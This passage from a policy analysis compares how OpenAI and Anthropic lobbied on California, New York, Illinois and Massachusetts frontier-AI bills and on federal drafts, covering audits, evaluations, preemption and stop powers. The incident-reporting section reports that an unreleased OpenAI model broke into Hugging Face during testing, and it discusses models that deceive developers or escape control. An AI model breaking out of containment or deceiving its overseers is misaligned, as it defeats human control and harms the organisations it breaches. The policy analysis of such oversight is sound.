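Six days later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and its own version. It now believed, though it was not certain, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," and it expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that a state agency could issue binding requirements for auditors.

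The letter was weaker than an endorsement, since Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and it came only after legislators had removed much of what the company disliked. But Anthropic wrote it before the final votes, while its largest competitors were trying to defeat the bill. It did so even though many of its requests had failed and its July letter would have allowed it to stay out.

### OpenAI's case against SB 1047 and the sponsor's reply

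OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in its own letter, sent the same day, August 21. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It said a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that states would compete with the federal government for the few people qualified to do the work. OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

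Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim is nearly right. OpenAI objected to who would regulate, including the bill's plan to give enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board. It did not say that any particular safety duty was too costly or would not work, and it said it supported the goal of safe development.

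OpenAI asked California to leave regulation to the federal government, which had no binding rule for frontier models. As alternatives, it named three bills in Congress that it supported. As OpenAI described them, one would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to computing resources for research, and the third would pay for AI education. On that description, none of the three would have put a duty on OpenAI or set a binding rule for frontier models.

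Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument," because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024). His reply addressed the threat to relocate but not a related warning by Representative Zoe Lofgren, which OpenAI quoted, that companies might not release some models in California.

Google and Meta opposed the bill too. According to LAist, Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California," and Google wrote that it would make the state one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions. CalMatters (2024) reported that opponents more broadly argued that compliance costs would hurt startups and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open-source tools. Musk, who runs xAI, said California should pass the bill, according to the Reuters explainer *Big Tech wants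 AI to be regulated*.

The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, but Newsom vetoed it in September. He still rejected OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and said that a state-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

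### How SB 53 changed before Anthropic endorsed it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report.

Legislators then narrowed it further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes, which it said were meant "to address opposition concerns." Among them, legislators:

- removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030
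- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- let companies send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to a state office in confidence instead of publishing them

The text that included these changes is dated September 5, 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8.

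The final bill also matches much of what Anthropic had wanted from SB 1047.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety protocols say | Mostly adopted | Adopted |
| No new Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but another agency received some of its powers | No such division |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Not adopted | No such duty |
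| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Not adopted | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Not adopted | Covers certain employees only |
| Shared liability if a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe | Adopted in a similar form | Not in the bill |

Anthropic endorsed a bill already close to its own preferences, but this does not prove that it wrote the terms. The governor's experts had recommended a disclosure-based approach, and trade associations were asking for many of the same changes.

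The last row is the exception, and it weakens the endorsement. In August 2024, Anthropic listed incentives to make safety plans effective as one of three essential elements of any law. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 makes a company's plan enforceable but does little to prevent the plan from being weak.

SB 53 added little to what Anthropic already did, and in its endorsement Anthropic (2025) presented the bill mainly as protection against competitive pressure to cut back on safety. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards than the bill required, and regulators to be able to update the rules, a power legislators had just reduced. It did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

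The timing still gives the endorsement some weight because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill a year earlier. Anthropic was also the only frontier developer on the committee's list of registered supporters. The committee did not list OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft as supporters or opponents.

The opposition came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote jointly that they would oppose the bill unless legislators changed it. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also argued that a law aimed at large companies would miss small developers of dangerous models, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. That argument deserves to be taken seriously, since the governor's experts had also made it,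 but the groups were also asking legislators to extend duties beyond the largest companies. The letter may not show the groups' final view, since the committee noted that some organizations might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

### OpenAI's request to count other agreements as compliance

OpenAI addressed SB 53 without naming it. In August 2025, four weeks before Anthropic endorsed the bill, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

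OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing models for national security risks. Under its proposal, it would have met California's requirements almost immediately, whatever they turned out to be. The request is classified as constraint-removing.

Lehane made a reasonable argument for his proposal. He wrote that federal testers can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state does not have, and that repeating similar paperwork for several governments does not make a model safer. A state could accept that argument and still check that the other framework covers the same requirements as its own law. Lehane's wording would have required only that a developer sign, and would have let it choose between a European code backed by a law and a voluntary federal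 agreement.

SB 53 contains a stricter version of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an acceptable way to comply with the incident-reporting rules, but only if their standards are at least as strict as the state's. The provision does not mention the EU code, and the committee's analysis does not say whether OpenAI's letter influenced the provision.

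Lehane's statement a year later that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 does not change the entry for September 2025, which is still "silent."

### New York and the objection to a patchwork

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, set fines for breaking its transparency requirements of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum under California's SB 53, and up to $30 million for later ones. Its whistleblower protections also covered contractors. For a company already subject to SB 53, the signed law's main addition was a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

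OpenAI praised New York's law in July 2026, seven months after the governor signed it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that New York had shown that the California approach could work in other states.

Developers on both sides of these disputes complain about differing state rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it used the word "patchwork" and said a federal law would be better. The companies disagree about what states should do in the meantime. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that Congress would probably not act in time, and more than two years later Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law.

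How much a patchwork of state laws burdens developers depends on which requirements differ. A developer can satisfy two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Different definitions and forms need more legal work, but the heaviest duties fall on large companies, which can pay for it. The objection to a patchwork is stronger when states want their own technical tests. Several evaluators with different methods could take up the time of the same few safety researchers, and a leak from any of them could expose a model's weaknesses.

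### Liability and audits in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, a bill that would limit the liability of frontier developers. The two companies later agreed on a second Illinois bill.

Each company's position matched its earlier statements. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for liability protections in return for voluntarily sharing information, and that August it warned California that a liability regime could push smaller developers out of the state. Anthropic had argued since 2024 that developers should share responsibility for catastrophes they could have foreseen.

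The best argument for limiting liability is that a developer that releases a model for download can't watch what every user does with it, and the possibility of an enormous judgment could keep useful models off the market. Anthropic answered in its July 2024 letter that developers do control how they train a model, so they have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

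The two positions also imply different kinds of law. A legislature can set strict rules in advance, or set few rules and hold companies liable for harm. Anthropic wanted few rules in 2024 and relied on liability to make up for the lack of them. If a state also limits liability, it needs much stronger rules in advance, or developers will have little legal reason to do more than the minimum.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is constraint-removing. Anthropic's opposition is harder to code. The coding rules classify it as non-constraining because Anthropic asked only that legislators not pass the bill, and rejecting the bill would create no new duty. That understates Anthropic's position, because it was asking to remain exposed to lawsuits that the bill would have limited. A count of self-binding requests will miss cases like this, so a coder should record them separately.

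Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit in which an outside body checks whether a developer is following its own safety policies. Both companies had endorsed the bill by the week in May 2026 when the Illinois House passed it unanimously, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Technology trade groups opposed it, including the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A political group with OpenAI ties expressed support only after the vote.

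OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is its most persuasive in the table. OpenAI supported the bill while it still contained the kind of requirement that legislators had removed in California and New York. SB 315 was also the strictest frontier safety bill that any state had passed.

The companies accepted only a limited burden by endorsing the bill. Transformer judged that it was "not a particularly burdensome" bill and that the companies' support suggested they expected compliance to be manageable. As with SB 53, a company can make compliance easier by promising less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already provided for a yearly outside check of its main procedures, so the audit would add less for Anthropic than for a developer without such a check. The bill also passed without a single vote against it, so its passage probably did not depend on either company.

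Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, told Transformer that safety advocates would not accept "a weak deal on federal preemption" and that stronger state laws improved their bargaining position. If he is right, a company that endorses a state bill also helps set the minimum that a later federal law must meet.

### The split over outside evaluations in Massachusetts

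After Illinois, OpenAI changed its argument about state laws. In 2024 it had wanted frontier safety left to the federal government. In his July 2026 post, Lehane encouraged states to pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amounted to a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls reverse federalism. These laws would have in common a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits.

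He also wrote on July 15 that states should avoid "policy creep" and should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. On July 24, the Massachusetts Senate approved a review of that kind.

The Massachusetts provision is part of a large economic development bill. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that it would require leading developers to let outside organizations evaluate the catastrophic risks of their frontier models at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would look for risks of an event that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing AI. A separate annual review, similar to the one in Illinois, would check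 compliance.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate provision |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Whether the company follows its own policies and makes required disclosures | The same, plus how dangerous its models are |
| How often | Once a year | Compliance once a year; model risks at least every 120 days |
| Who sets the standard for judging risk | The company | The outside evaluators |
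| Anthropic | Supported | Supported |
| OpenAI | Supported | Prefers the Illinois law |

The Illinois and Massachusetts rules differ in more than their schedules. Under the Illinois law, a company could pass its audit by faithfully following a poor policy. In Massachusetts, an evaluator could publish a finding that the company had followed its policy and the model was still dangerous. The evaluators would use their own guidelines, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation's Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026).

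Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could help defend against the dangers legislators were worried about. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, said inconsistent rules do not mean more safety: "It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, in which a mechanic checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

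Fowler's comparison gives a fair idea of the extra work. It also illustrates the gap the Massachusetts provision is meant to fill, since a mechanic who checks only lights and wipers can't say whether the engine is safe. His point about delay is less convincing under the terms Ryan reported, which set a regular schedule for evaluations and do not let the state block a model. Evaluations could still slow a release if evaluators need the engineers who are preparing it, or if a company chooses to wait for a good result before releasing the model.

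OpenAI's concern about expertise is more persuasive. The people best able to judge a model's use in cyberattacks or weapons may need classified information, which a private evaluator chosen under a state law may not have. Massachusetts would avoid part of the problem by relying on outside organizations instead of its own officials, but it could not give them access to classified federal information.

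Google also disagreed with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

The bill would also constrain Anthropic, though less than a developer without similar voluntary practices. Under its own policy, Anthropic already promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which is close to the bill's four-month cycle, and METR has reviewed parts of those reports. But the bill would require outsiders to make the assessment every time, and Anthropic could not end the arrangement by revising its policy. On the scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 for added constraint, SB 53 scores 0 for Anthropic, SB 315 scores at most 0.5, and the Massachusetts provision scores at least 0.5. The Massachusetts provision scores closer to 1 for OpenAI.

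Anthropic may also have a commercial motive. Rules that match what a company already does cost its rivals more to follow, and Anthropic would gain if customers came to see outside evaluation as a mark of quality. OpenAI may have a similar motive for wanting states to stop at requirements it has already accepted.

State Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the provision, agrees with the companies that regulation should be a federal priority, but thinks states should put safeguards in place (Moberg 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). He made the case at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop. The legislators behind the three earlier state laws also want to go beyond disclosure. In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked leading companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful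 models until safety research catches up, with independent verification. The plan would be an agreement among companies, not a law, and *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, presented it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, among other events.

The Massachusetts provision may not become law. The House passed its version of the economic bill 148 to 2 without any rules for frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Finegold is one of the six negotiators. Governor Maura Healey, who is trying to attract AI companies to the state, left the safeguards out of her original proposal. The bill will expire at the end of the session unless both chambers approve a final text by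 January 5, 2027.

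## The federal rules that developers have drafted for themselves

A company that drafts federal rules can decide whom they cover, who enforces them and which state laws they replace, whereas legislators have already chosen most of a state bill's wording by the time a company endorses it. OpenAI and Anthropic both drafted federal rules in 2026. On June 2, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework the same month. Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it confidentially with a few congressional offices. Politico published that draft on October 16.

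Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable plans. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier AI but did not ask for any enforceable federal duty in return.

The leaked draft is rougher than the two June plans. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes 37 pages, last edited on September 29, with an empty findings section and brackets or blanks in place of penalty amounts. The text never names Anthropic, but the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a spokesperson calling its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." These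 statements are enough to treat the draft as a request from Anthropic, even if the company would have accepted changes.

### Four texts compared

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is a useful comparison because it covers the same subjects and comes from legislators of both parties. Its entries are based on the text sent to the U.S. House of Representatives and, for state law, on BillTrack50's summary. The entries for the leaked draft are based on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Rijo, Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models.

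| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with extra duties for "large" ones; no figures | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Above 10²⁵ operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending |
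| Disclosure | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework, reports on new models, risk reports every six months | Published safety plans | Safety framework, reports on new models, confidential reports on internal use about every three months |
| Independent evaluation | Yearly compliance audit; periodic technical assessments; CAISI testing before release, once CAISI is ready | Regular reviews by a qualified evaluator, who publishes the findings | Every 180 days, by evaluators who certify themselves | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest, a licensed assessor reports at least every six months |
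| Incident reporting | For deployed models; no deadline given | Within 15 days | Within days; evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who can stop a model, and on what showing | Nobody; CAISI may only recommend changes | Several options, none of them recommended over the others | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce proves a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
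| State law | Congress should displace state laws on the same frontier risks | No preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Displaces state rules on disclosure, incident reports and evaluation | Displaces new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

Both June plans would bind the developers that wrote them far more than the letters of March 2025, in which only four of 58 requests were self-binding. OpenAI's blueprint lists seven minimum elements for a federal law, from risk evaluations to penalties, and all seven would apply to OpenAI. The blueprint also asks for stricter controls on chip exports, which would bind others, and for preemption, which would remove constraints.

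The proposals would add fewer constraints than they appear to, because they overlap with the companies' existing obligations and promises. State law already requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework, report incidents and pay for audits. Anthropic has already promised, in its own policy, a risk report every three to six months. The larger additions are OpenAI's proposal for federal testing before release and Anthropic's proposal for penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

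#### OpenAI's test without a veto

Under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, a developer would give CAISI one of its most capable models before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards within a deadline set by law, and could recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

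CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments." In 2023, OpenAI had advocated licensing, which lets the government refuse permission. Under the 2026 plan, a developer could publish a reply to a federal report that its model was dangerous and release the model anyway. It would face bad publicity and perhaps liability in court, since OpenAI also wrote that liability law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors." That is a retreat from its 2025 request for liability protections, although opposing only "blanket" protections leaves room for narrower ones.

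OpenAI also wanted the testing duty to begin only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, which depends on Congress's budget and has no set date. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore described the blueprint as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" that reads like a list of obligations. OpenAI has a fair reason for this order, because unskilled testers could delay a safe model or pass a dangerous one, but the duty could still take a long time to begin.

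#### An incident the two plans might have missed

The three published texts define a reportable incident differently, and the difference would have mattered in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing.

The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the break-in. Anthropic's framework counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause of the framework covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The break-in might have qualified under that clause, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes reporting incidents "involving deployed models," and it had not deployed this one.

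OpenAI published the blueprint a month before the break-in. In September, the company asked for a requirement to notify any organization whose security a model bypasses, which would fill part of the gap.

### Which companies Anthropic's threshold would catch

Anthropic's framework applies to a developer that builds a model requiring more than 10²⁵ operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

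Four hypothetical developers show how this compares with existing law and with the FRONTIER Act. The Act adds up three years of revenue and spending, so the example assumes that each company's figures stay the same for three years and that all its revenue comes from AI.

| Developer | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Anthropic's framework | California's main duties (SB 53) | FRONTIER Act |
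|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | $8 billion | Covered | Covered | Very large |
| B | 5 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $500 million | Covered, by revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | $1.5 billion | Covered, by spending | Not covered | Large |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | $400 million | Not covered | Not covered | Large |

Anthropic would extend coverage to companies like Developer B, a successful business whose models are somewhat behind the frontier. Developer C is a well-funded newcomer with little to sell yet, so California's revenue test doesn't cover it. Developer D has the same model size as C but a smaller budget, and only the FRONTIER Act imposes more than basic duties on it.

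OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly pass both of Anthropic's tests, since they train models at or near the frontier, which costs well over $1 billion a year. Microsoft easily passes the spending test, but because it relies partly on OpenAI's models, whether it passes the compute test depends on the models it trains itself. Anthropic's list would probably be longer than California's estimated five to eight companies, since its compute threshold is ten times lower and heavy spending can substitute for high revenue.

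The threshold therefore doesn't exempt the developer that proposed it, whereas a tiered bill can. But it could miss a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may take less computing power to train over time, and suggested that a test based on capabilities might eventually be needed.

### What Anthropic recommended and what it left open

Anthropic's framework puts its proposals in boxes. Most are headed "recommended," but the box on stopping unsafe models is headed "possible approaches," so readers who skip the headings will overestimate what Anthropic asked for.

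| Subject | Recommended | Offered as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Reviews starting within six months of the law's enactment; published standards for evaluators; proof of independence | Licensing; government ratings; random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases |
| Penalties | For skipping evaluations, failing to publish a framework or failing to report incidents, and for misleading statements | Fines for releasing a model whose risks the developer has not adequately reduced |
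| Stopping a model | Some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases | A ban on further releases until the developer corrects a violation; limits on models already in use |
| Limits on the regulator | Safeguards against overbroad discretion | Action only through a court; temporary orders that lapse if a court does not uphold them |

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* was right about the general aim but made it sound firmer than it was. Anthropic wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter such deployments, and that governments could begin with something lighter. Large fines might count as deterrence without giving governments any power to block. The coding rules classify the duties in the recommended boxes as self-binding, and the request for a blocking power as provisionally self-binding at most.

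One quite strong option would let an agency act against a developer on any of four grounds: missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The first three grounds would not require the government to prove that the model was dangerous. A company that obstructed its evaluator could lose the right to release its next model for that reason alone.

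### What changed in the private draft

Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft bill as the framework's proposals in legislative form. In three places it was weaker than the framework.

#### Evaluator standards

In June, Anthropic recommended published standards for evaluators and suggested that the government explore licensing them. It warned that developers might look for "whichever evaluator(s) will ask the least of them," and proposed ratings and random assignment to prevent this.

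The draft left out the standards and the license. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications, and the department could not set standards for them later. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to Hashim, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Anthropic had identified the same problem four months earlier.

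The payment rule is less of a problem than it sounds. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers pay for their yearly compliance audit on the same condition. That bill differs in how it treats the assessors who judge whether safeguards are adequate. They would need a federal license and could lose it if a model they had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. The bill also makes licensed assessors immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the risk of losing their license would be their main reason to be careful.

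#### The power to stop a model

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for mass harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft covers harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers harm from chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

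The procedure matters more. Under either text, if an evaluator concludes that a model on public sale could soon help someone release a biological weapon, the evaluator must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

- Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could then issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. According to PolicyRisk, a developer that defied it could face criminal as well as civil penalties.
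- Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to petition a court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to either of them, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. If the department won, the first suspension would last 45 days.

The framework had already listed a court's approval as an option. But it had also mentioned temporary orders that could come before a court ruling, and grounds for action such as a missing or obstructed evaluation. Under the draft, as Politico described it, the government could block a model only when there was an imminent risk of mass harm. Anthropic chose nearly the lightest of the approaches it had listed in June.

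#### Preemption

Under the framework, Congress should displace state law only if its own law "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework," and then only for narrow functions such as testing for catastrophic risks. Without a strong federal law, states should keep their full authority.

The draft would have stopped states from making their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. It lacked the evaluator standards that Anthropic had recommended in June, so it did not meet Anthropic's condition for preempting any state law. Hashim reported that the draft would also have kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, a restriction that is not in the FRONTIER Act.

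The draft kept other parts of the June position. It left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and resolved ambiguities in the states' favor.

### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Hashim called the draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market. He also thought the draft would make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are under existing law, because it would close off the state route and make the federal one difficult.

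Hashim's other main complaint was that the draft could not adapt. The Commerce Department would have no power to define a safe model, and states would lose their power to fill the gap, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gives the department 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and requires it to review them every year. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might become able to fully improve itself in 2027. If he is right, a law that only Congress can update could be out of date within months.

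Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security requirements and in its treatment of automated AI research and of models that escape containment. The draft also sets a lower, and therefore stricter, compute threshold.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of a long reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to become law.

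| Subject | Cimino's defense | What he offered to change |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Federal standards make sense for disclosure and incident reports; the draft keeps state liability law | Make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down |
| Stopping a model | The power is substantial and needs protection against abuse | No specific change, but he agreed the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power |
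| Harm thresholds | The figures come from California law | Consider whether they should be stricter |

Cimino can defend the thresholds well to anyone who prefers the FRONTIER Act, since that bill uses the same figures. His case for a court is also stronger than the critics allowed, because Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock (2026) noted in *Congress Should Do Something* that the company received no due process and that the legal basis was questionable.

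Cimino compared the draft to workplace safety law, under which officials ask a court to stop an imminent danger. Mowshowitz answered that a factory hazard is an ordinary danger that a court can weigh against the benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to block first and argue afterward. A judge doesn't necessarily have to approve a suspension in advance, because a court can review it after it takes effect, and the company's losses in the meantime are easier to repair than a mass-casualty attack. But an official could misuse such a power, or merely threaten to, and a company whose model is withdrawn for several weeks might lose customers permanently.

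The critics and Anthropic also disagreed about which government powers the draft would leave in place. Stanciuc reported that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If Cimino is right, the government could repeat what it did to Fable 5, and the draft would protect Anthropic less than critics supposed.

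No revised text appears to have become public since Cimino promised new wording on preemption. On December 7, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account fits poorly with the spokesperson's endorsement of the draft in October. The draft still belongs in a record of Anthropic's positions, alongside the later statements, because congressional offices received it as the company's view of what a law could look like.

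### How new federal duties can leave a developer with fewer

The effect of preemption is easiest to see one subject at a time. A company that has to obey several laws on the same subject can usually satisfy them all by meeting the strictest. Let S be the strictest state requirement and F the federal one:

- without preemption, the company must meet the larger of S and F
- with preemption, it must meet F alone

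In the first case, a federal law can only add to the company's duties, but in the second it reduces them whenever F is smaller than S, even if the company had no federal duties before.

A pending Massachusetts provision would require an outside evaluation of model risk at least every 120 days, or about three a year. Anthropic's draft would require one every 180 days, or about two.

| Situation | Required evaluations per year |
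|---|---|
| State laws in force now | 0 |
| Massachusetts provision becomes law | 3 |
| Massachusetts provision and a federal rule like Anthropic's, without preemption | 3, if one evaluation can satisfy both |
| Anthropic's draft, with preemption | 2 |

Anthropic's draft would add two evaluations a year compared with current law, but if Massachusetts acts first, the draft would remove one. Anthropic had publicly praised the Massachusetts provision that its draft would apparently have displaced.

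A thorough evaluation twice a year could constrain a company more than a superficial one three times a year, so the lack of standards for evaluators matters a great deal here. Massachusetts would let evaluators apply their own guidelines, and the federal draft would have replaced those evaluators with ones who certify themselves.

#### OpenAI's reverse federalism

Under reverse federalism, Congress would eventually adopt the states' matching laws nationally. The blueprint describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the foundation for a federal law, "not its endpoint." It would add federal testing and periodic assessments.

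If Congress copied the strictest version of every state duty, OpenAI would lose none of its current obligations and gain the federal ones, so the blueprint would increase its obligations overall. But OpenAI did not specify which version Congress should copy. For example, the states set different deadlines for incident reports, and the blueprint gives none.

OpenAI would gain protection from later state laws. In the blueprint, it asks Congress to preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks," a phrase that covers much more than the duties states have already enacted. Preemption would reach the Massachusetts provision and probably any state requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down. OpenAI asked for assessments of frontier models by organizations that CAISI certifies, so it accepts outside assessment in principle but objects to states requiring it.

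OpenAI's proposed timing could leave a gap between state and federal rules. The company wanted preemption to start once the federal framework was in place, but federal testing to start only once CAISI was ready. If Congress passed both in one law, state rules might lapse on the day the president signed it, years before the first mandatory test. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating, but the blueprint does not include such a provision.

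#### The Great American AI Act draft

The draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call. Its reporting deadline was looser than New York's and Illinois's, but Bullock argued that its other duties were much stronger than those that states had.

Bullock starts with the Illinois law, which requires audits that follow "generally accepted" standards, though the field has hardly any, and gives no agency clear power to write them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a strong incentive to be lenient. The federal draft would have let CAISI license auditors and write detailed rules for them, with a budget of $100 million a year. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock cited xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a brief, general framework. Under a minimum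 standard, xAI would therefore have had to do more than companies that already publish detailed frameworks.

The preemption clause weighed against these gains. For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development broadly enough to include choosing training objectives and deciding whether a model is safe to deploy.

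Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its stated subject. He relied on a Supreme Court case about slaughterhouses. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Court struck the ban down because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same logic, a state could not get around the AI clause by regulating a chatbot's release if the company could comply only by changing how it trained the model.

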